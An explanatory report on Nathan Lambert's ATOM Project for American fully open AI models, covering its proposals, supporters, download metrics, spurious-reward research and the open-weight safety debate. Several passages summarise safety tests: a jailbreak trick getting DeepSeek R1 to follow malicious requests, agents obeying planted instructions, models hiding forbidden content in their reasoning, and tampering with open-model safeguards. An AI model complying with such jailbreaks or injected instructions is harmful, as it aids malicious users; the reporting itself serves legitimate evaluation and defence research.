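# The ATOM Project: Nathan Lambert's call for American fully open AI models

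## What the ATOM Project proposes and who supports it

The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project is a campaign for the United States to build and give away leading AI language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher then at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, began the campaign in July 2025 as "The American DeepSeek Project", after the Chinese company DeepSeek. He relaunched it under its present name a month later. He argues that American companies keep their best models to themselves while Chinese companies publish theirs, so researchers and businesses, including American ones, increasingly build on Chinese work. He proposes concentrating funding so that at least one American laboratory, and in later versions of the proposal several, would have 10,000 or more leading graphics processing units (GPUs),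 the chips on which developers train AI.

### Degrees of openness

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training on text. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and train it further. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorts models by how much their developers release. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever else the developer keeps private. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and often with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Some models fall between open-weight and fully open, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which Nvidia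 publishes much but not all of the data.

Whether a model is open-weight or fully open doesn't determine its licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets people use, change and resell a model with few conditions beyond keeping the licence notice. Companies that write their own licences usually add more conditions. Meta's Llama models are open-weight under a custom licence, which for Llama 4 requires the label "Built with Llama" and the name "Llama" in the names of derivative models, and forbids certain uses. Alibaba's Qwen models are also open-weight, but are released under Apache 2.0. Ai2's Olmo is fully open and also uses Apache 2.0. Ai2 publishes its training recipes, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints too, according to the forum post *Ai2 and fully Open AI models*. A company choosing a model for a product may care only about the licence, but a scientist who wants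 to know why a model behaves as it does needs the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which are not available for Llama or Qwen.

### Lambert and his stake

Lambert finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 and joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for distributing open models. He moved to Ai2 in October 2023, as he recounts in *Farewell Ai2*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. There he led post-training for the Olmo models. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions and reasons. He also organised Tülu 3, a 2024 project that aimed to post-train Meta's own base model better than Meta had. He did the ATOM work in what he calls "weekend cram sessions". He left Ai2 at the start of June 2026; PlayPodcasts lists the audio version of the essay under 2 June.

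Since that month, Lambert has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, an American company that trains open models, and to another company, Mercor. He discloses both roles on his newsletter's about page, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, which also lists him as executive director of Trillium Labs. He described Trillium as "my new post-training non-profit" in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026). He therefore has a professional stake in the outcome, since more money for American open models would probably help both Arcee and Trillium. He had a stake in 2025 too, because Ai2 builds the kind of model he was asking others to fund. However, he says he invests only in index funds and stays out of venture rounds for companies in his field.

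### The July 2025 essay

Lambert launched the plan on 4 July 2025, according to the New Stack article that Price (2025) excerpted in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*. His essay, *The American DeepSeek Project*, set one target, a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years. With those models, the Chinese company had shown months earlier that a company could publish a system nearly as capable as the best in existence. By "fully open" Lambert meant released with its data, training code, logs and a record of the decisions made during development. He put the cost at roughly $100 million to $500 million over the two years, most of it for computing.

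Lambert's first stated goal was to make American or Western technology the default base for AI research again. His second, which was unrelated to China, was to lower the risk that advanced products could be built only on closed, for-profit models.

Lambert defined the target by scale because the largest models in common use had more or less stopped growing while training methods kept improving. A model of V3's size trained in 2027 should therefore perform far better than V3 did. He wanted the public to have fully open models with 2025-level abilities by then, though he thought even this was unlikely on current trends. He did not expect them to match the best closed models of 2027.

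Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but Lambert argued that the United States still needs its own, mostly because of trust. Nobody can prove that a Chinese model will never leave a vulnerability in the code it writes, though he thought such sabotage very unlikely in the near future. He also argued that Chinese companies will not engage as fully with American law on copyright or deepfakes. Because computing power in China is limited, he expected Chinese models to shift over time towards supporting a rival software ecosystem. He thought these problems were too deep for further training of a Chinese model to fix. However, the concern about hidden vulnerabilities applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot inspect, wherever its maker is based, so it supports full openness at least as much as American origin.

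### The August 2025 argument

The longer text, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, followed on 4 August, by the date in the Interconnects archive. Its argument runs as follows.

1. Research follows the models that researchers can obtain. People testing a new design or training method need weights to work on, and they choose the best ones available. Lambert's example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward during training whenever a program can confirm its answer, as with a sum. Researchers had studied the method largely on Qwen.
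2. Chinese companies now supply those models. Lambert counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models equalled or beat the best American one. The two countries' downloads stood about level, with China's growing faster; the campaign's later study, *The ATOM Report* (2026), puts the crossover in that same month.
3. Meta cannot close the gap alone. It was the only American company that regularly published its best models, and Lambert likened it to a single runner racing a team of five.
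4. Leading models need concentrated resources. He estimated 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, in a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The team would number between fifty and a few hundred people, and a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would let them run experiments alongside the main training run. The same money spread over many small projects would not produce a leading model, and neither would a shared public facility such as the National AI Research Resource.
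5. The United States should therefore pay for such clusters, on condition that the laboratories release their models, and should aim to have open models at the frontier within 6 to 12 months.

Lambert's argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the harm he draws from it. Weights cross borders freely, so American researchers can do good work on a Chinese model. In his own example, Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the Tülu 3 paper while working on Llama, and later researchers used the method on Qwen. This supports the claim that research moves to the best available model, but it does not show that the move harmed anyone's research. To establish harm, Lambert relies on other considerations, which he mostly lists rather than argues for: the attention and soft power that go to whoever builds the common tool,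 worries about censorship and insecure code, and a parallel with China's past dumping of subsidised exports.

The third premise was the first to become outdated. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models the day after the text appeared. In November 2025 the campaign added a list of thirteen active American developers to The ATOM Project website and conceded that the United States had about as many laboratories releasing good models as China, around twenty. It added that many of the American models were smaller and had tighter licences. The campaign kept the passage about the lone runner, although its case now rested on the size and licence terms of American models rather than the number of companies making them.

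The difference in licences has also become less clear since then. In his October 2026 lecture, Lambert said that Google had moved its Gemma 4 models to Apache 2.0, while two Chinese companies had attached revenue conditions to their Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 models. Lambert (2026) reported in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta returned to open weights that same month, after a long silence following Llama 4.

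### What changed between the versions

Lambert's plan became more ambitious and less strict between July and August. In July the target was a model two years behind the frontier. In August he wanted open models that would be "the best models in the world" within a year, in a range of sizes down to those that run on a phone. Full openness was the whole point of the July essay, but the August text calls the release of data, code and checkpoints "the best outcome", which leaves room for something less. A laboratory that released only weights would not have met the July standard, but it could reasonably claim to have met the August one, despite the words "truly open" in the project's name. Whether American laboratories have since met the campaign's demand depends on which standard one applies.

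The recommended number of labs also changed. In August, the headline recommendation was for America to maintain "at least one lab" with more than 10,000 leading GPUs. By late 2025, the recommendation on the campaign's site was for "multiple labs". This matched the body of the August proposal, where Lambert had already called for multiple clusters and centres so that groups could learn from one another and the effort could survive one failure. The estimated minimum size of a leading model had also fallen, from 200 billion parameters to 100 billion. The site gives no reason for the lower figure, though it is low enough to include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

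Neither version includes a budget. The Washington Post reported Lambert's estimate that 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million, so the chips for one laboratory would use up the July plan's entire lower figure.

Lambert introduced the campaign as "a community movement" and said outright that he was neither raising funds nor starting an organisation, a disclaimer repeated in It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?*. Newspaper readers may have got a different idea, because the Post wrote that the campaign "aims to create a U.S.-based AI lab", a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. The confusion is understandable, since Lambert called for a laboratory without naming anyone to run it. He addressed the call to companies, philanthropies and government agencies together and left open which of them should pay. The Post quoted him as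 saying that much of the difficulty was "a coordination problem".

### The signatories

By late 2025 the site listed fifteen notable supporters. The largest group, from companies and projects that make or distribute open software and models, includes Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face; Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write their models; and Vincent Weisser of Prime Intellect. Supporters from research institutions include Percy Liang and Christopher Manning of Stanford, Sergey Levine of Berkeley, and Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of Ai2, Lambert's employer at the time. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark also signed, as did Oleksii Kuchaiev, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, and Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis studies the chip industry. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and commented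 on a draft of the July essay, is the only signatory known mainly for policy work.

By signing, supporters agree only to let the campaign show their name and title in public. They do not commit money, chips or staff, or promise to release anything. They also sign as individuals, whereas Amazon and AMD themselves signed the July 2026 letter on open-weight AI that Microsoft published.

Several of them would gain if the campaign succeeded. Six of the fifteen work at organisations on the campaign's own list of American model builders: Delangue, Farhadi, Kuchaiev, Weisser, Liang and Manning. Nvidia would benefit both as a developer of open models and as the leading seller of the GPUs that every new laboratory would have to buy. Ai2 announced in *OMAI compute now live* that it has since obtained computing capacity for open models through OMAI, a programme that the National Science Foundation backs.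 Gurley's interest is less clear. His stated reason, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025), is that many open models improving on one another should outpace any single company. Lambert told his Harvard audience that some investors favour open models to protect companies they have already invested in, though he did not name Gurley.

Signatories with an interest of this kind may still be right. People who train or distribute models for a living are well placed to know whether American researchers lack good ones, and the list is fair evidence that many of them believed this in 2025. It is much weaker evidence for the proposed remedy. Nobody published the names of those who declined to sign, and readers cannot tell from a signature whether the signatory accepts the figure of 10,000 GPUs, the deadline of 6 to 12 months, or the claim that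 research leadership depends on where a model was made. Gurley, Delangue, Manning, Kuchaiev and Patel had all signed by the week of the launch, when the headline demand was for at least one laboratory, and their names later appeared under a demand for several.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, was among the backers whom the Post and It's FOSS named in August 2025. He appeared to have something to lose, since OpenAI's main business is closed models, though the company was about to publish open weights of its own that week. Kwon is not among the fifteen supporters on the later list, but the site shows only a selection, so his absence does not establish that he withdrew.

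## Measurements of China's lead in open models

Most of the campaign's figures come from *The ATOM Report*, which Lambert and his Interconnects colleague Florian Brand published in April 2026 and revised in May. It extends the data the campaign used to make its case in August 2025. Because the people measuring America's lag are also campaigning for American models, it matters how they count and whether others get similar results.

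### How Lambert and Brand count

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 models that take in and produce text, all released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and classifiers, because small specialised models can dominate download totals without much effect on the technology. They assign each model to China, the United States or Europe by the headquarters of the organisation that released it.

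Lambert and Brand mainly measure downloads from Hugging Face, which counts any request for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it. They also count derivatives, the models that other people make by training or adapting a released one. Uploaders name the parent model in a tag. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only repackaged for personal computers. To measure actual use, they rely on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter gave them monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens, the fragments of words that make up a language model's input and output.

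Cumulative downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in late July 2025, though the report's charts label the crossover as August. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, taking share mostly from European models at first and later from American ones. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

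One company accounts for most of the lead in downloads. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads, and 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on them. All other Chinese developers together had roughly 200 million downloads, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama. Traffic on OpenRouter is spread more widely, with DeepSeek at 31% and the phone maker Xiaomi at 27% in January 2026, which is consistent with Lambert's statement in August 2025 that China had at least five strong laboratories. But if Alibaba stopped publishing models, China would lose much of its advantage in new downloads and derivatives.

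China's lead looks smaller in counts of all existing derivatives than in counts of new ones. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 of Google's models. Google and Meta together therefore had about 140,000, nearly as many as Qwen. The same report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. This is strong evidence of reliance on Chinese models, although "adaptation" includes compressing a model or converting it to run on a particular chip, which Nvidia and AMD do partly to show off their hardware.

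### Adjusting for size

A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and programmers often load it in automated tests. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined.

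To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has t days after release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among leading models in size class b. There are seven size classes, and a mixture-of-experts model's class depends on its total parameter count. A RAM above 1 means that the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at that age. The metric uses tenth place rather than the average because one very popular model can raise a class's average tenfold.

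Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was 500,000, so its RAM was 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million downloads after 30 days, only slightly more, but its RAM was 13.1 because large models usually get fewer downloads. The table gives figures for several models 60 days after release.

| Model | Developer's country | Size class (parameters) | Downloads | RAM |
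|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | China | 1–5 billion | 6.3 million | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | China | 10–50 billion | 12.7 million | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 100–250 billion | 6.5 million | 13.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | United States | 100–250 billion | 5.2 million | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 100–250 billion | 3.2 million | 6.7 |
| GLM-5 | China | Over 250 billion | 6.6 million | 9.1 |
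| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Over 250 billion | 0.3 million | 0.5 |

After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had a RAM of 20.3. Lambert and Brand take such scores as a sign of American models' relative popularity, which complicates the campaign's claim that American open models are in decline. However, GLM-5, a Chinese model from Z.ai, reached a similar score of 20.2 after 30 days before falling back.

RAM is also biased towards recent models, because it compares models at the same age but not at the same date, and total downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. A model released in 2026 therefore has a larger audience than many of the models that set its cutoff, such as Mistral's large models from 2024. This bias doesn't explain why Nemotron 3 Super beat Qwen3.5-122B, since they came out within weeks of each other. Early scores can also be a poor guide to later downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer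 than 700,000 downloads after 90 days, but Lambert and Brand's list for late May 2026 gives it 16 million, the fourth-highest total in its class.

In those May lists, the American model gpt-oss-120b led the class between 100 and 250 billion parameters with 37.8 million downloads, almost as many as the next nine models combined. Above 250 billion, the eight Chinese models in the top ten had about 95 million downloads, against 25 million for the two American ones, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024. The campaign's call for very large models therefore addressed a real gap, but models of that size account for few downloads.

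### How far to trust the counts

Downloads are a poor proxy for use. Automated software tests may download the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers is counted once. Hugging Face's figures also miss downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but argue that the trends are consistent across every source they have.

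The report removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but left later months unfiltered. China took the lead almost exactly where the two series join, and its lead grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads in the unfiltered months. Unfiltered data could inflate American counts too, so this is no reason to doubt that China leads, but the size of its lead is less certain than the precise totals suggest. The report also gives two totals for the tracked models, 2.04 billion downloads in one place and "over 3 billion" in another, without reconciling them.

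*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the best check. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. They covered 851,000 models of every kind, from June 2020 to August 2025. They ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching models that hardly anyone uses. For example, one popular program for running language models automatically downloads a small 2022 model from Meta whenever its developers test a change.

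China still led on this stricter count, with 17.1% of recent downloads to the United States' 15.8%. The crossover therefore doesn't depend on Lambert and Brand's choice of models or on repeated downloads. But the margin was small, and the data end before most of the later growth. More than half of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated users and international online groups, many of whom repackage other developers' work. Downloads are counted under whoever uploaded the copy, so a Qwen or Llama model repackaged by one of these uploaders counts for neither country.

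China's share of downloads varies greatly with the method. It is about 56% of Lambert and Brand's total, but 41% in Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the official People's Daily (人民日报). That is nearly nine times what Lambert and Brand reported eight months earlier, and growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

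The OpenRouter figures need even more caution. Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's ten leading open models, so their report that Meta's share fell to zero by August 2025 means only that no Llama model made the top ten. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users are a limited group and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. The shares also leave out closed models. In late November 2025, with closed models included, only one of OpenRouter's top nine was Chinese.

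This had changed by the week to 22 November 2026, when six of the top nine models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, against 19 trillion for the three American models. OpenRouter's total traffic that week was 210 trillion tokens, or 30 trillion a day. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for businesses, was by then processing more than 40 trillion a day on its customers' customised models alone. OpenRouter therefore handles only a small share of the market, and probably an unrepresentative one. Lambert now publishes daily figures on Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard*, but he calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

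### Performance of Chinese and American models

China also leads on performance, though by less. Lambert and Brand tracked the best open model from each region on two scoreboards. Arena rates models using people's votes between two anonymous answers, while the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines scores on standard tests. Chinese models overtook American ones on both in late 2024, around the release of DeepSeek V3, and were still ahead in January 2026.

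Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people pick the best model by default. Their download figures don't fit this well. Most downloads are of small models that are far from the top of either scoreboard, and DeepSeek, whose model put China ahead on Arena, had only 128 million downloads by January 2026. Qwen's wide range of sizes probably explains more of its popularity than its performance does.

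The newest comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out two days before and scored 323, which closed models had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

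Raschka's figures also support Lambert's claim that the United States has lost ground. Llama 3.1 405B, then the best American open model, was 71 days behind the closed models when Meta released it in July 2024. Ergo, now the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one, was 64 days behind, about as close as Llama had been.

### The distance to closed models

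In August 2025 Lambert wanted American open models to be the best in the world, so catching up with China would not be enough. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account.

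The gap is wider in some areas. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, tune their models to questions they can see, and makers of open models do this more. If so, comparisons that rely on public tests, including some of those above, make open models look better than they are.

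Analysts disagree even about the trend. The same 17-benchmark analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has been two to three and a half months since. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within weeks of each other, so an estimate for that winter depends heavily on which of them an analyst takes as the best open model.

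### Open-weight and fully open models

The data support Lambert's claims that Chinese companies now supply the most downloaded and adapted open models, and that the best of these outperform the best American ones. They offer less support for his view that the remedy is very large models. According to 腾讯科技, Hugging Face's summer report found that, among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters had received 83% of downloads and those over 100 billion only 1%. An American laboratory could regain much of the lead in downloads with small models, but these would not give researchers the frontier-level systems Lambert wants them to have.

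Nearly all of these figures concern open-weight models, whereas Lambert called for fully open ones in his July 2025 essay. China has no comparable lead in fully open models. Those that Lambert listed in his Harvard lecture come from Ai2, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other groups outside China. Comparatively few people use them. Ai2's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, and only two fully open models appear in Lambert and Brand's top tens, Pythia-160M and SmolLM2-135M, both with fewer than 200 million parameters.

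Openness is declining in general. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data received 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. An American company could overtake Qwen on every measure in *The ATOM Report* without releasing any training data.

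## Research value, misuse risk and the debate over restrictions

Lambert's argument for full openness is mainly scientific. Researchers who don't know what a model was trained on can't easily tell whether a new method gave it a new ability or only brought out one it already had. A 2025 study he co-wrote is a good test of this argument.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method Lambert had used as his example in August 2025. The method normally rewards only correct answers, but they also tried bad rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model, for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

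| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

On Qwen, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they contain no information about mathematics. On Llama 3.1 8B and Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, the bad rewards mostly did not help, and some lowered scores. This was a problem for the many researchers who had tested new training methods only on Qwen, since a method could look successful there when random rewards would have done nearly as well.

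Researchers still disagree about the cause. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to the training algorithm's limit on how far each update can change the model. This limit favours behaviour that is already common, so even random rewards can strengthen it. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing out computer code, which was useful.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, suspected instead that Qwen's training data had included the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its earlier training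 data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse.

Some of the original gain may also have come from how the model was tested. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score, so training partly taught the model to handle the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argued that several studies of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, had used baseline scores that were too low.

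Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. Its authors believe their training problems were new to Qwen, because the problems' sources don't appear among those listed for the model. They could have searched Qwen's training data to check this if Alibaba had released it.

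This supports Lambert's case for full openness, but not the rest of his proposal. Wu and colleagues found strong evidence of memorisation using only the weights and well-designed tests. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of them, OLMo 2, was already fully open. So the experiments do not show that researchers need an American model trained on 10,000 GPUs. Researchers might still need a large model to learn whether such results hold at the sizes companies use, but none of these experiments tested that.

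Lambert has since made a more modest case for open models, telling Turing Post that they would be "the engine for the next ten years of AI research" but would never catch up with closed ones. This fits his July 2025 plan for a model two years behind the frontier better than it fits his August demand for the best models in the world.

### Whether Chinese models are hard to trust

Lambert also argued that users cannot fully trust Chinese models because of censorship and possible flaws in the code they write. US government tests partly support this. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528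 (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered false or misleading as the American models did.

These are signs of weak safeguards and political bias, not sabotage. Three of the four American models were closed, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a model's country from the effects of openness and each company's spending on safety.

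In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in about 19% of ordinary tests, but in about 27% when the prompt mentioned that the software was for a system in Tibet. This result is closer to Lambert's worry about code. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of the model's political training than deliberate. Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer Chinese models may behave differently.

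American open models may share some of these weaknesses. The cloud company Ubicloud compared two Chinese models and Nvidia's Nemotron with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. It found that an open model could refuse a request in its final answer while its written reasoning contained the forbidden material. Standard tests count this as a pass because they check only the final answer. Ubicloud also used Claude to help run and write up the study, so the study would be worth repeating independently.

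Lambert now puts more weight on users' ability to correct such problems. In his founding essay on Interconnects, he wrote that further training could not fix many of the problems with Chinese models, citing R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained by the American company Perplexity. A year later, he and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, defended open models in general in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, published on Interconnects. They argued that openness makes models safer because engineers can "tune out unwanted model behaviors, like censorship", and borrowed the programmers' saying that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are easy to find. The saying fits the training data and code of a fully open model much better than the weights alone, because nobody can spot a flaw in billions of numbers the way a programmer can in a line of code.

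Distrust of Chinese models can affect the market even when it is unjustified. Lambert said in 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek. Those companies are potential customers for an American alternative.

### The safety objection

The strongest objection to the campaign is that developers cannot take back weights once they publish them, which is true of any powerful open model, wherever it comes from. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter in favour of open models, says that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

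The developer also cannot rely on the safeguards it built in. Researchers at the University of Waterloo found that they could tamper with every open model they studied. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, Thinking Machines, an American company that releases open-weight models, likewise does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard.

Neither problem matters much while models are weak, but models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by months rather than years. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight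 Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. If so, defenders need to prepare urgently, and a ban on open models would achieve less.

### Evidence on misuse

The danger a release adds depends on what people can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this idea of marginal risk central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked what harm was possible with existing tools such as web search, what defences existed, and how much an open model changed either. Their main finding was that existing research was too thin to measure the marginal risk, although Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, describes the paper as having shown that language models raised documented risks only very slightly.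 Models have since improved so much that the paper's conclusions about risk are now mainly of historical interest.

Developers have since tried to measure the risk directly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). These versions still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

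Thinking Machines did something similar with its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and trained versions of the models that would comply with harmful requests. It found no significant new danger compared with open models that people could already download.

If each developer applies this standard by comparing its model only with those already released, a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. The standard also suits the July version of Lambert's plan better than the August version. An American model that only matches a Chinese one adds little new ability, but one that becomes the best in the world goes beyond what people can already download, possibly in dangerous subjects too. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

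Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The models did worse on tests of dangerous biology but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material better than models with ordinary safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web.

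The method seems to work less well for hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model scored only 33%. General improvement therefore raised the score about six times as much as the removal lowered it. This fits Thinking Machines' suggestion that dangerous biology depends heavily on specific facts, which a developer can withhold. Hacking probably depends more on general programming skill, which customers want.

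### Replies to the safety objection

Lambert does not claim that open models are harmless, but in July 2025 he argued that society cannot stay safe by confining AI to a few companies, because AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He said people should instead design systems that "expect it to be pervasive". He admitted that this would not be easy and did not say how to do it, which leaves a gap in his proposal to release much stronger models within a year.

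Florian Brand, Lambert's co-author on *The ATOM Report*, compared open and closed models in a June 2026 essay, *The Myth of unsafe Open Source AI*. According to Lambert's summary, Brand argues that users regularly get past the safeguards of closed models and cause real harm, while the feared harm from open models remains hypothetical. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that closed models are secure. But we can learn little about the risks of stronger open models from the past harm of weaker ones, and a company can at least cut off a user or fix a closed model after an attack.

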